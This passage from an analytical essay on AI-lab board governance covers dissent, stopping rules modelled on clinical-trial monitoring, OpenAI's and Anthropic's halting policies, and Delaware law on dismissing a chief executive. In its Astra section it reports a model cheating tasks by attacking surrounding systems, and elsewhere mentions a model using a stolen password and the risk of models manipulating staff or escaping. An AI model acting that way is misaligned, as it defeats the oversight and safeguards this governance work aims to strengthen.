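Finding someone who sincerely disagrees could take days in a crisis. A board can agree on two or three names in advance, or appoint directors who already disagree. Paul Christiano published his estimates of the risk of losing control of AI before he joined OpenAI's safety committee, so his colleagues have no reason to think he is playing a part when he raises that risk. But if he agrees with the majority on a decision, the committee would need to hear dissent from somebody else.

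### Running the discussion and returning to it

The chair should speak last and avoid an early show of hands. Nemeth told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time. This suggests that discussion after a vote seldom changes the result. It doesn't prove that the first ballot causes the verdict, because the majority may often have had the better case.

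A board can also hear an objection and then fail to use it. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2020) found that dissent led groups to consider more perspectives, and that pausing to recap step by step helped them fit those perspectives together. The study had only 12 groups of four in each condition, but the method is easy for a board to try. After each main argument, the chair can state how it changes the board's estimate of the likelihood of harm, the size of the loss or the cost of a halt, then ask the person who made the argument whether the summary is fair.

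If a decision can wait a day or two, the board can hold a second meeting before making it final. Porchlight Books' *Let's Get Persian* recommends a "second-chance meeting" and cites Herodotus, who reported that the ancient Persians made important decisions once drunk and once sober, and acted only if they agreed both times. But directors who only sleep on a decision may come back more certain. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that groups look for supporting information after making a preliminary decision, so the second meeting needs material that the majority did not choose.

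After choosing a stock to buy, staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. Nobody has tested the method in an experiment, and a board rarely has several days. But one director and an outside expert could write a four-page memo overnight while a short pause keeps the model out of use. They should have to defend it in person, because a memo that nobody defends is as easy to ignore as the AI was.

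### When the accused executive is the missing dissenter

Managers who want to continue are usually in the room when a board considers a halt. But when directors secretly consider dismissing the chief executive, they exclude the person most likely to disagree and best placed to answer the charges. They also tend to confide in sympathetic colleagues. This creates a like-minded group, the kind in which Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found the most one-sided search for information.

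In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors decided to dismiss Altman without consulting him or Brockman, the two directors most likely to argue against it. A devil's advocate among the four could have asked who had checked the 52-page memo, but would not have known what Altman said to Jason Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. The other three would also have been aware that the advocate was only playing a role.

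Directors have several reasons to hear the executive before voting. He may have facts that nobody else has, such as an email that puts a damaging screenshot in context. He can name witnesses his accusers did not think of. If the directors ask about things they can check, his answers are also evidence, especially when he is accused of dishonesty. And employees who later learn that the board dismissed their leader without hearing him may doubt its reasons.

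The argument against a hearing is that it warns the executive, who can then lobby individual directors, put pressure on witnesses who work for him, delete messages, or call investors and staff before the board has explained anything to them. A chief executive accused of misleading people may also be very persuasive in person, so he could win back the directors without giving them any good reason to trust him.

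A rough calculation shows when a hearing is worth the risk. Suppose the directors are 80% sure that the charges justify dismissal, and that a hearing would reveal the mistake in half of the cases where the charges don't. The hearing then prevents a wrongful dismissal 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5). If *r* is the chance that a warned executive blocks a justified dismissal, the hearing leads to a wrongful retention in 0.8*r* of cases. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the hearing is worthwhile as long as *r* is below 12.5%.

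| How sure the directors are | Both mistakes equally harmful | Keeping a bad executive is three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Hear him if *r* is below 33% | Below 11% |
| 80% | Below 12.5% | Below 4% |
| 95% | Below 2.6% | Below 0.9% |

By this reckoning, directors who are very sure have the least to gain from a hearing, but they may be sure only because they have been talking to people who agree with them. They should ask how confident they would be if their main source were wrong. At OpenAI, that would have meant setting aside everything in the memo that came from Murati.

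The board has more influence over *r* than over its own certainty, because *r* depends mostly on how much time the executive has. Three weeks' notice would let him contact everyone who matters. The directors can instead start by preserving the company's records, interviewing the witnesses they can trust and settling who will take over. They can then call him to a meeting, put the specific charges to him and vote a few hours later, which would give him time to answer but little time to organise. A chief executive who is also a director may have a legal right to notice of the meeting, so the board's lawyer should check this first.

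The outside directors should hire that lawyer themselves rather than use the company's own, because company lawyers normally report to the chief executive and may be witnesses, as Kwon was. A lawyer who answers only to the outside directors can question people without reporting back to management. The directors should also instruct the lawyer in writing to look for facts that would clear the executive. Better still, they could hire a second lawyer to read the file and report only on its weaknesses. The second lawyer would still be playing an assigned role, but could point out real gaps, such as a witness nobody has questioned, whatever the lawyer personally believes.

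An honest executive may not be able to find old messages or reach a witness within a few hours. If his answer raises a serious doubt that the board can't settle that day, the directors can put him on leave instead of dismissing him, and hear him again, with his own lawyer present, once the facts are known. Leave limits his authority over witnesses, but it is harder to keep quiet than a private hearing, and some employees will treat it as a dismissal. The board therefore needs the interim leader's agreement and a date for the second hearing before it puts him on leave.

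## Deciding in advance when to stop

Hearing from critics takes time, and a board in a crisis may not have much. Directors can save some of it by deciding early, while no launch is near and nobody's job depends on the answer, what would make them halt a model. It is harder to ensure that they or their successors will stick to that decision.

### Plans, triggers and binding rules

Pre-commitment means binding oneself in advance to take a stated action if a certain condition occurs. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up a choice can strengthen a negotiator, because opponents who know he can't back down have to adjust to him. A developer whose rules force it to halt could likewise tell impatient investors that it has no choice. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), focused more on people who distrust their own future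 judgement. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing without sailing to his death, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him.

Few boards have anyone who can hold them to an earlier decision. A majority of directors that promises to halt a model under certain conditions can repeal the promise a few months later. Delaware law also limits how far a board can bind its successors. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the state's Supreme Court struck down a measure that would have kept newly elected directors from using one of the board's powers for six months. To bind itself more firmly, a company can put the rule in its certificate of incorporation, which is its founding document, or make the promise to an outsider who can enforce it, such as a regulator.

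Elster later doubted that constitutions work like Ulysses' ropes, because the people who write them mostly bind others. Directors who write a rule about halting also bind future managers and directors, who may know more than they do.

Advance decisions come in three strengths:

- **A plan** states what people intend to do. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company plans to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to reach a dangerous level of capability.
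- **A trigger for review** obliges people to meet and decide, but leaves the decision open. Under a Google DeepMind policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the company's governance bodies would review the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold.
- **A binding rule** settles the action as well. For models at its highest level of danger, which it calls Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

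A stopping rule is a condition, set before the data arrive, that requires people either to stop an activity or to review it. A board should know which of the two its rule requires. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment. Those conditions could not bind a company if its managers were free to rewrite them.

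### Whether deciding in advance changes what people do

Psychologists have mostly studied advance decisions as if-then plans, such as "if it is Monday at eight, then I will go for a run". Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests, with more than 8,000 participants in total, and found that the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74% of people who had only a goal. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) later analysed 642 tests and found that this figure ranged from about 61% to 75%, depending on the outcome measured.

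Effects outside the laboratory are often smaller. When Milkman and colleagues (2011) prompted employees to write down the date and time they planned to get a flu vaccination, the share who got one rose from 33% to 37%. Carrera and colleagues (2018) had gym members plan their visits and found that planning made no difference.

Two experiments come closer to a boardroom because groups made the plans. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2015) gave groups a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool their facts to find the best option. Groups that only had the goal of deciding well rarely found it. Those that also planned to review the advantages of the rejected options just before recording their decision found it significantly more often. In the other experiment, Wieber and his colleagues had groups invest in a failing project. Groups made smaller further investments when they had planned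 to judge the project as a neutral observer would. A chair could print both plans at the top of the voting paper.

If-then plans help people do what they already want to do but might forget or put off. But by the time the condition occurs, some directors may no longer want to stop. They will have approved the model, spent money on it and defended it in public, which can lead to escalation of commitment.

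In the best-known experiment on why people put more into a failing course, Staw (1976) had business students play the finance chief of a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million for research, while others read that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million of the new money. The other groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million, even when a predecessor's choice had done just as badly. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) combined the later research and confirmed that people put more into a failing course when they made the first decision themselves, and when admitting failure would threaten their view of themselves.

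Simonson and Staw (1992) tested ways to reduce escalation and found three that worked: making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, judging people on how they decided instead of on the result, and setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it. The decision-makers were again students, but Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) found something similar among managers, who tended to stick with a failing product launch even when they received better information. Managers were more likely to stop if they had committed to a stopping rule before the launch or were new to the decision.

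For a board, this is better evidence than the research on if-then plans, because the participants had a reason to carry on. It also suggests that a director who joined after a model was approved, or who voted against approving it, should lead any review of whether to halt the model. But none of the participants had both written the rule and had the power to change it.

### How clinical trials stop

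Medical researchers have the most experience of deciding in advance when to stop. Patients in a large trial may get a new drug for years before the researchers know whether it works. If early results show that the drug is killing people, somebody has to notice and end the trial. The doctors running the trial shouldn't see those results, because knowing them could change how they treat patients. The company paying for the trial has money at stake. Since the late 1960s, many trials have therefore given this job to a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no financial interest in the result.

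Before any results arrive, the committee agrees a charter that states which data the members will see, how often they will meet, how they will vote and what would lead them to recommend stopping. The researchers and the sponsor attend an open session on practical matters, such as how many patients have joined. They then leave, and in a closed session the members compare patients on the drug with those not on it, using figures prepared by an independent statistician. The committee's advice is not binding, but sponsors usually follow it.

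A safety committee at an AI developer could copy most of this if it had its own analyst. It would also need a closed session at every meeting, even routine ones. OpenAI's directors had to meet secretly to discuss Altman in 2023, whereas a regular monthly private session would not have raised suspicion.

### Why repeated checks need stricter thresholds

Suppose a drug has no effect. If researchers compare the two groups in a trial once, and treat as real any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they have a 5% risk of wrongly finding an effect. If they check five times as the data build up, and stop the first time they find such a difference, the risk rises to about 14%. It would be 23% if each check used only new data, but it is lower because each check includes the patients from earlier ones.

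Statisticians deal with this by making the early thresholds stricter. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm risk of 5%, the difference at look *k* must exceed 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors, where a standard error measures how much the difference typically varies by chance. The simpler Haybittle–Peto boundary, from work in the 1970s, requires very strong evidence at every early look and leaves the final threshold almost unchanged.

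| Look | Risk of a false alarm so far, with a 5% threshold at every look | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Haybittle–Peto threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 4.1% | 5% |

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had such a committee. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs clearly made heartbeats more regular, and the trial tested whether they also saved lives. Its designers had planned to test only for benefit, but the monitoring committee added a boundary for harm.

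In April 1989 the committee recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The trial's main measure was deaths and cardiac arrests caused by irregular heartbeats, and there were 33 in the drug group and nine in the placebo group. By a simple calculation, that gap is about 3.7 standard errors. It would cross the Haybittle–Peto boundary at any look, but it would cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary only from the second of five looks onwards, because the threshold at the first is 4.56. Two sensible rules could therefore have led to different decisions on the same results, which is why a committee chooses its rule before it sees them.

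A board can set stricter thresholds without demanding near-certainty before it halts a model. Trial committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and a board should tolerate many false alarms if a halt would do little harm compared with the possible loss. The board needs to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate over a year of checks, since a company that checks one measure every week at the 5% level would have about a one in three chance of a false alarm within the year.

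Repeated checks also affect the decision to restart. If a board halts a model after an unusually bad test result, the next result will probably be better even if nobody has fixed anything, because part of the bad result was chance. An improved score on the same test is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

The committee could use the 22 deaths in the placebo group to estimate how many deaths to expect without the drugs. An AI developer has no such group, so if 40 customers report break-ins after a model's release, nobody knows how many of the break-ins would have happened anyway. A developer could make this kind of comparison for common harms by releasing a model in stages to randomly chosen customers, but not for a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

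Trials also have one main measure, agreed on at the start. AI developers run dozens of tests, which makes false alarms likely and lets people choose afterwards which result counts. OpenAI's definition of Critical capability in cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Someone has to judge how many systems are enough and which ones count as hardened, and OpenAI accepts that crossing a threshold is a matter of "holistic judgment".

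A test can become unreliable if a model sees the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it had seen the answers in training and built a new test from 20 recent flaws. A drug trial committee never has to replace its measure partway through for this reason.

The biggest difference is that deaths in a trial accumulate, so the committee can act on the early ones to prevent the rest. With AI, the first harm might already be a disaster. Developers therefore base their rules on what a model could do instead of on harm it has already done. This is sensible, but it makes the rules easier to dispute, because managers can always argue that a dangerous ability will never lead to harm.

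### Astra and OpenAI's rule on halting

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest test so far of whether a safety framework works as a pre-commitment. The Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, lists safeguards for models at its second-highest level, High, but none for models at the highest, Critical. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it did. The rule was to halt development until someone specified the missing safeguards.

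On 7 August 2026, when the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It had not updated the framework when it confirmed the level. Not For Private Gain argued that the company was improvising the safeguards "at the moment of need" when it should have taken them from an existing standard.

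Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends partly on the wording. The rule required OpenAI to specify safeguards but did not explicitly require it to include them in a new edition of the framework. On 18 August OpenAI described the controls it now required, including stronger isolation of the computers that run a model's code and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. On this reading, the rule worked as intended, because OpenAI slowed down, worked out what it needed and then carried on.

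However, some of Astra's training continued in August under the new controls, while much of the other work remained paused. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators in May, OpenAI stated that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to the rule on halting, it would have had to stop all development of Astra on 7 August until the safeguards were specified, even if it only suspected then that the model had reached the Critical level.

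The safeguards may well have been good. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. The earlier model tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, nobody outside the company can tell whether 91.5% was a pass, because OpenAI had not published a pass mark before it knew the score. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient 25 days after it first suspected the danger, and its own managers both set the standard and judged whether the safeguards met it.

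In practice, the rule triggered a review. It made OpenAI stop some valuable work and look for better protection, which is more than a plan would have done, but it did not specify in advance how much protection was enough.

The framework also gives managers most of the power over the rule. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and appoints the Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve one-year terms. Leaders can decide without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". Changes to the framework go through the same process. The board can reverse a decision, but someone must first bring it to the directors' attention.

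OpenAI's strictest promise, to stop development at the Critical level, is also the hardest to enforce. California can fine the company for breaking the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but Not For Private Gain points out that the framework leaves this promise out.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic acknowledged in an early version of the policy that compliance might require scientific breakthroughs, which implied a pause of unknown length if they did not come.

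Later versions of Anthropic's policy made the promise easier to keep. One allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Anthropic had also not defined its next level of danger, though Hastings-Woodhouse observed that it expected to reach that level within two years. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under stricter protection, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights.

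The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company instead committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap for safety work. It would still delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether these conditions are met, and in a close race they could nearly always doubt that they were ahead.

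### Do rules always yield?

The two companies' records give reason to doubt that developers will keep promises to halt. A company gives up almost nothing when it makes such a promise, which may help it recruit cautious researchers and reassure governments. If the condition for halting later occurs, the people who would lose by halting can also change the rule. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977, showing that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once others have relied on the announcement. Hastings-Woodhouse expects competition to undermine developers' safeguards even if they specify them perfectly. She argues that a government running its country's only AI project could keep to its thresholds because it would have no domestic rivals, although it would still have foreign ones.

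The argument against rigid rules is that they do harm because the people who write them know too little. Anthropic wrote its first policy before anyone knew how many rivals it would have or how fast they would move. If it had kept to the policy and stopped alone, the world might have had the same dangerous models and one fewer cautious developer. A permanent halt to Astra might also have kept a useful tool from people who find and repair security flaws. Developers' ideas about what is dangerous change too. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe risks and made AI's ability to improve itself a separate category. A rule tied to the old list would have focused the company on the wrong risks.

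Each argument explains some of the changes, but outsiders have trouble telling which, because a company will publish reasons for revising its policy whether it has learned something or is no longer willing to follow through. Timing is the best clue, since a change made when no model is near the threshold probably reflects learning, while one made eight days before a release invites suspicion even if it was right.

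Researchers can amend a clinical trial's plan during the trial, for example if another study shows that they chose a poor measure. To keep the results from influencing the change, the people who decide on it should not have seen the results so far. A board could similarly allow changes to its rule at any time but apply the old rule to any model that the company has already begun to test. The safety committee would have to approve each change, and the company would publish it before it took effect.

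A rule can also include its own exceptions. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change publicly, and that it remains more protective than the rival. This is better than an unwritten exception, because outsiders can hold the company to the conditions. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. A board could ask an outside evaluator to confirm that they are before the company lowers its requirements.

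### Who may start a halt

A rule also has to specify who can invoke it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that any member of the technical staff should be able to stop a training run at once. Her proposal was for a US government project, but most of the design would suit a company. The employee would contact one designated person, who would stop the run. That person would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause in writing to the teams that monitor risk and compliance. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a credible threat would reach the board within several more hours.

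Her precedents come from industries where a junior worker may see the danger first. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and many construction firms let workers refuse a task they think is unsafe. But a car factory loses only a few minutes of production when the line stops, and everyone can usually see the fault.

Letting more people trigger a pause also leads to more false alarms. If each of *n* people has a chance *q* of wrongly triggering a pause in a year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table assumes that *q* is 1% and that each person has a 5% chance of noticing a real emergency and acting on it.

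| People who can trigger a pause | Chance of a false alarm in a year | False alarms expected in a year | Chance that somebody stops a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 99% |
| 500 | 99% | 5 | Almost 100% |

Going from ten people to 50 more than doubles the chance of catching an emergency, but going from 100 to 500 barely raises it and adds false alarms. Real employees share information and assumptions, so they tend to be wrong together, which makes the last column too optimistic. A company also can't know in advance which 50 people will see the warning. At OpenAI in May 2026, one team noticed the agents' message board.

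Suppose the company lets 50 people trigger a pause, and the chance of a real emergency in a given year is 2%. Only about one alarm in 28 would be real. Whether that is good enough depends on how long each alarm stops the work. If an emergency would cost $20 billion and a pause removes 80% of the risk, an hour's pause that costs $1 million is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 16,000 is real. A long halt that costs $2 billion is worthwhile only if the probability of a real emergency is at least 12.5%, far higher than the one in 28 implied by an alarm alone. This is the best argument for letting many people start a short pause and requiring more evidence and more senior approval to extend it.

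Hastings-Woodhouse also considered that an employee might sabotage the project by raising false alarms. A company could let staff only request a pause, and have a risk team answer quickly. She thought this might be too slow if a model could escape within hours or minutes, and that requiring senior approval to extend a pause beyond an hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do. After several false alarms, people may also stop believing them, and employees who have stopped an expensive run for nothing may hesitate to do it again. Simonson and Staw's finding about judging people on how they decided applies here, so managers should treat a careful false alarm as good work. The board can check whether they do by asking what happened to the last person who raised one.

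Automatic triggers avoid some of this hesitation. OpenAI published early guidelines for frontier training on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report, describes their main provisions. A training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Someone from another team writes a report attacking the case that the run is safe, and the training team has to answer it. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case, the company starts a prepared procedure to pause every run that relies on it.

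On paper, these rules are much stronger than those that applied to Astra in August, because one cautious executive can stop a run. But the reviewers all work for the chief executive and could find it hard to use their vetoes repeatedly. The guidelines let the safety committee see the safety documents but do not mention giving it a veto. A board that wanted the committee to have one could add it in a sentence.

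### Who may lift it

The people who want to restart usually have more energy than the people who want to wait, so the rule for lifting a halt needs at least as much care as the rule for starting one. If any one of several executives could lift it, the most optimistic of them would in effect decide for everyone. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed that the technical team first present a safety case, and that the board then need a supermajority to resume training. She would use simple majorities for decisions the board can easily reverse, such as approving a new testing method.

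A supermajority guards against one mistake at the price of another. Suppose that each of five directors has a 30% chance of misjudging whether a model is safe, and that their errors are independent:

| Votes needed to restart | Chance of restarting a dangerous model | Chance of keeping a safe model halted |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% | 16% |
| Four of five | 3% | 47% |
| Five of five | 0.2% | 83% |

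Requiring four votes makes sense if restarting a dangerous model would be much worse than delaying a safe one, especially since the board can vote again when it knows more. But voting again brings back the problem of repeated looks. If managers asked every week and the directors judged afresh each time, a dangerous model would have about a 27% chance of getting four votes within ten weeks. The board should refuse to vote again until somebody brings new evidence. Directors who have read the same papers also tend to make the same mistakes, so a fourth vote adds less protection than the table implies. On a board of four, an ordinary majority is already three votes, and anything stricter gives every director a veto.

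The four directors in the earlier example, whose model had used a stolen password, asked one of them to draft the conditions for restarting. She might require that engineers have found the cause and can reproduce it, that the repaired model passes tests that nobody used during the repair, and that someone outside the repair team has written the best argument for waiting. She also has to decide what happens if the directors can't agree. If the halt ends automatically after two weeks, managers who want to restart only have to wait. If it continues until the board votes to end it, two stubborn directors could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. One solution is to end the halt after 48 hours unless the board votes to extend it, and to make any extended halt last until the board votes to end it. A halt caused by an employee's mistake would then last two days at most, and managers who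 wanted to end a longer one would have to make their case to the board.

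## Removing a chief executive: law, votes and succession

Directors can usually dismiss a chief executive by a simple majority vote, without giving a reason. The executive's contract may require a large payment but rarely guarantees the job. A dismissal can still fail if the directors hold the vote improperly and a court undoes it, or if staff, investors or suppliers won't accept the result. This section describes Delaware law, which applies to OpenAI and Anthropic.

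### How directors can act

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* sets the basic rules for board votes. A board can vote only if a quorum attends, normally a majority of all its seats. A majority of the directors present then decides. On a board of six, a quorum is four, so three votes could dismiss the chief executive if two directors were absent. If all six attended, it would take four votes.

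Boards hold regular meetings on an agreed schedule, and directors can call special meetings for a particular purpose. A board can also act without meeting if every director consents in writing. At an ordinary Delaware company, the document that four of OpenAI's six directors signed in November 2023 could not have dismissed Altman by itself, because the other two directors, Altman and Brockman, had not signed it. Nonprofits can adopt different rules in their founding documents.

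The board can also give a committee of outside directors nearly all its powers, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. The committee's members can then act in writing if they all agree. A chief executive who sits on the board will be present when it votes to create the committee, so creating one is easier in a quiet year than in a crisis.

| Route | Warning a chief executive who is a director must get | Votes needed |
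|---|---|---|
| Regular meeting | None, unless the bylaws require it | Majority of those present |
| Special meeting | Notice that doesn't mislead him about the purpose | Majority of those present |
| Written consent of the board | He has to sign | Every director |
| Committee he doesn't belong to | None, once the committee exists | Majority at a meeting, or every member in writing |

Dismissing a chief executive doesn't take him off the board. Only shareholders can remove a director of a Delaware company, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. Unless his contract requires him to resign, the former chief executive keeps his vote and his right to see board papers. If he controls enough shares, he can replace the directors who dismissed him. The Delaware Code's *§ 228. Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021) lets shareholders with enough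 votes do this in writing, without a meeting or any notice.

### The secret plan at Allegro

Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Texas company that sells software to energy traders, in 1984. In 2007 and 2008, investors paid $40 million for a stake. Allegro had projected revenue of $85 million for 2010 but took in less than $35 million. By 2012 its five directors were Klaassen, two representatives of the investors, and two outsiders, Raymond Hood and George Simpkins.

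The Delaware Supreme Court described what followed in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Jacobs, 2014). In July 2012, Hood told Klaassen that three directors could vote him out. In September, Hood and Simpkins warned him that his job was in jeopardy. By mid-October, the other four directors had decided to replace him at the next regular meeting. They held two calls to prepare and had a law firm draft the resolution. They didn't tell Klaassen, because he still had access to the company's bank accounts, intellectual property and employees.

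The directors needed Allegro's general counsel at the meeting so that he could carry out the dismissal immediately. Hood emailed Klaassen that the lawyer should come to discuss the investors' shares, a reason Hood later admitted was false. On 1 November the four directors asked Klaassen to leave the room, confirmed their decision, called him back and told him. They then voted to make Hood interim chief executive, and Klaassen abstained.

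Klaassen at first helped Hood learn the business. He negotiated to become a consultant, joined the committee that set executives' pay and commented on Hood's contract. He also told ExxonMobil, a major customer, that Allegro was dysfunctional. In June 2013, seven months after the vote, he sued to get his job back, arguing that the directors had given him no notice and had deceived him.

Klaassen lost on both points. The court held that directors need no notice of a regular meeting, or of what the board will discuss there, unless the company's rules require it. The preparatory calls didn't count as secret meetings because the directors took no official action until 1 November. The court also ruled that deception could make the board's decision voidable, meaning that a judge may cancel it, but not void from the start. A person who has accepted a voidable decision can't challenge it later, and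 Klaassen had behaved as though he accepted this one.

The court therefore never decided whether Hood's false email was enough to reverse the dismissal. The directors might have lost if Klaassen had objected the next morning.

### Where secrecy becomes deception

Later cases suggest they would have taken a serious risk. In *Optimiscorp v. Waite* in 2016, Strine wrote for the same court that it was uncomfortable with the idea that "cliques of the board may confer and sandbag a fellow director". That board had used a special meeting to take away a director's power to appoint most of its members, apparently after hiding the plan from him. He had also been removed as chief executive, but a temporary court order restored him five weeks later.

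A decision in October 2025 went further, according to the law firm Morris James (2025). Three of a company's five founders had dismissed the other two as officers at a special meeting. The agenda mentioned governance problems but no dismissals, and it proposed a bigger role for one of the two. The judge cancelled the dismissals, although the three would have won the vote even with an honest agenda.

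The same rule can protect a board from a chief executive. QLess, which makes software for managing queues, removed its co-founder Alex Bäcker as chief executive in June 2019. He kept his seat on the board and controlled another, which his father held. By that November two other directors had resigned, so the Bäckers had two of the three remaining votes. But the board had five seats, so they still needed the third director, Jeff Anderson, for a quorum.

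Bäcker had given Anderson the impression that he supported the new chief executive. Once Anderson joined the meeting, the Bäckers dismissed the new chief executive, reinstated Alex and changed the quorum rule so that they would no longer need Anderson to be present. In *Bäcker v. Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P.*, Montgomery-Reeves (2021) upheld a ruling that cancelled these actions because Bäcker had actively deceived Anderson. Hill and Turner (2021) point out that the lower court had suggested it would have been harder to intervene if the Bäckers had only plotted in secret.

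Directors can therefore stay silent before a regular meeting, but they can't lie. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* adds that a misleading half-truth may also let a judge cancel the decision. An agenda can list a private session of the outside directors without giving its subject, but it shouldn't list a budget discussion that nobody intends to have. A board that holds a regular meeting every month never has to wait long for one, and it can hear the chief executive there before voting.

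### How much the directors must know

Judges rarely ask whether a dismissal was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A rational decision stands unless the person suing disproves one of these points or shows that most of the directors had a personal interest in it. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) quoted an earlier description of the rule as "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates".

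In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court found directors grossly negligent and personally liable for approving the sale of their company with too little preparation. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for $55 a share. He called the directors together on a Saturday in 1980 and told them about the sale for the first time. They listened to him for about 20 minutes, had no study of the company's value and did not read the agreement. According to *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, they approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, relying entirely on his word. The court ruled against them even though they were experienced businesspeople and the price was well above what the shares were trading for.

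The decision alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware allowed companies to excuse them from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have done so, but a court can still block or cancel what their directors decide.

Laster's case shows that a board may be able to act on much less than proof. Directors of the grocery chain Market Basket suspended their chief executive partly because of rumours that his allies were planning a walkout, and one director admitted that he hadn't tried to verify them. Laster accepted this because the directors also had years of experience with the chief executive, and because deciding how much to investigate is a business judgment. The law firm Goodwin (2026) concluded that good process often decides these cases, and that strong financial results don't protect a chief executive.

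A board could meet this standard and still dismiss the wrong person. The rule mainly prevents judges from replacing directors' judgement with their own, so it is a poor guide to how carefully directors should check their facts.

### Whose interests the directors serve

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, while directors of a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, owe their loyalty to its purpose. Nonprofit directors may therefore have to dismiss a chief executive who is making the organisation rich but leading it away from that purpose. Usually the state attorney general, rather than an investor, can challenge them. If a nonprofit has no voting members, its rules may also let directors remove one another, as OpenAI's rules did when its board removed Altman and Brockman as directors.

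Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit, the company's stated purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Delaware law treats them as having done this if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and decided in a way that some person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally at least 2%, can sue over how directors strike this balance. These rules give directors a lot of freedom to dismiss a chief executive over safety, but they also protect directors who keep a chief executive for the sake of profit.

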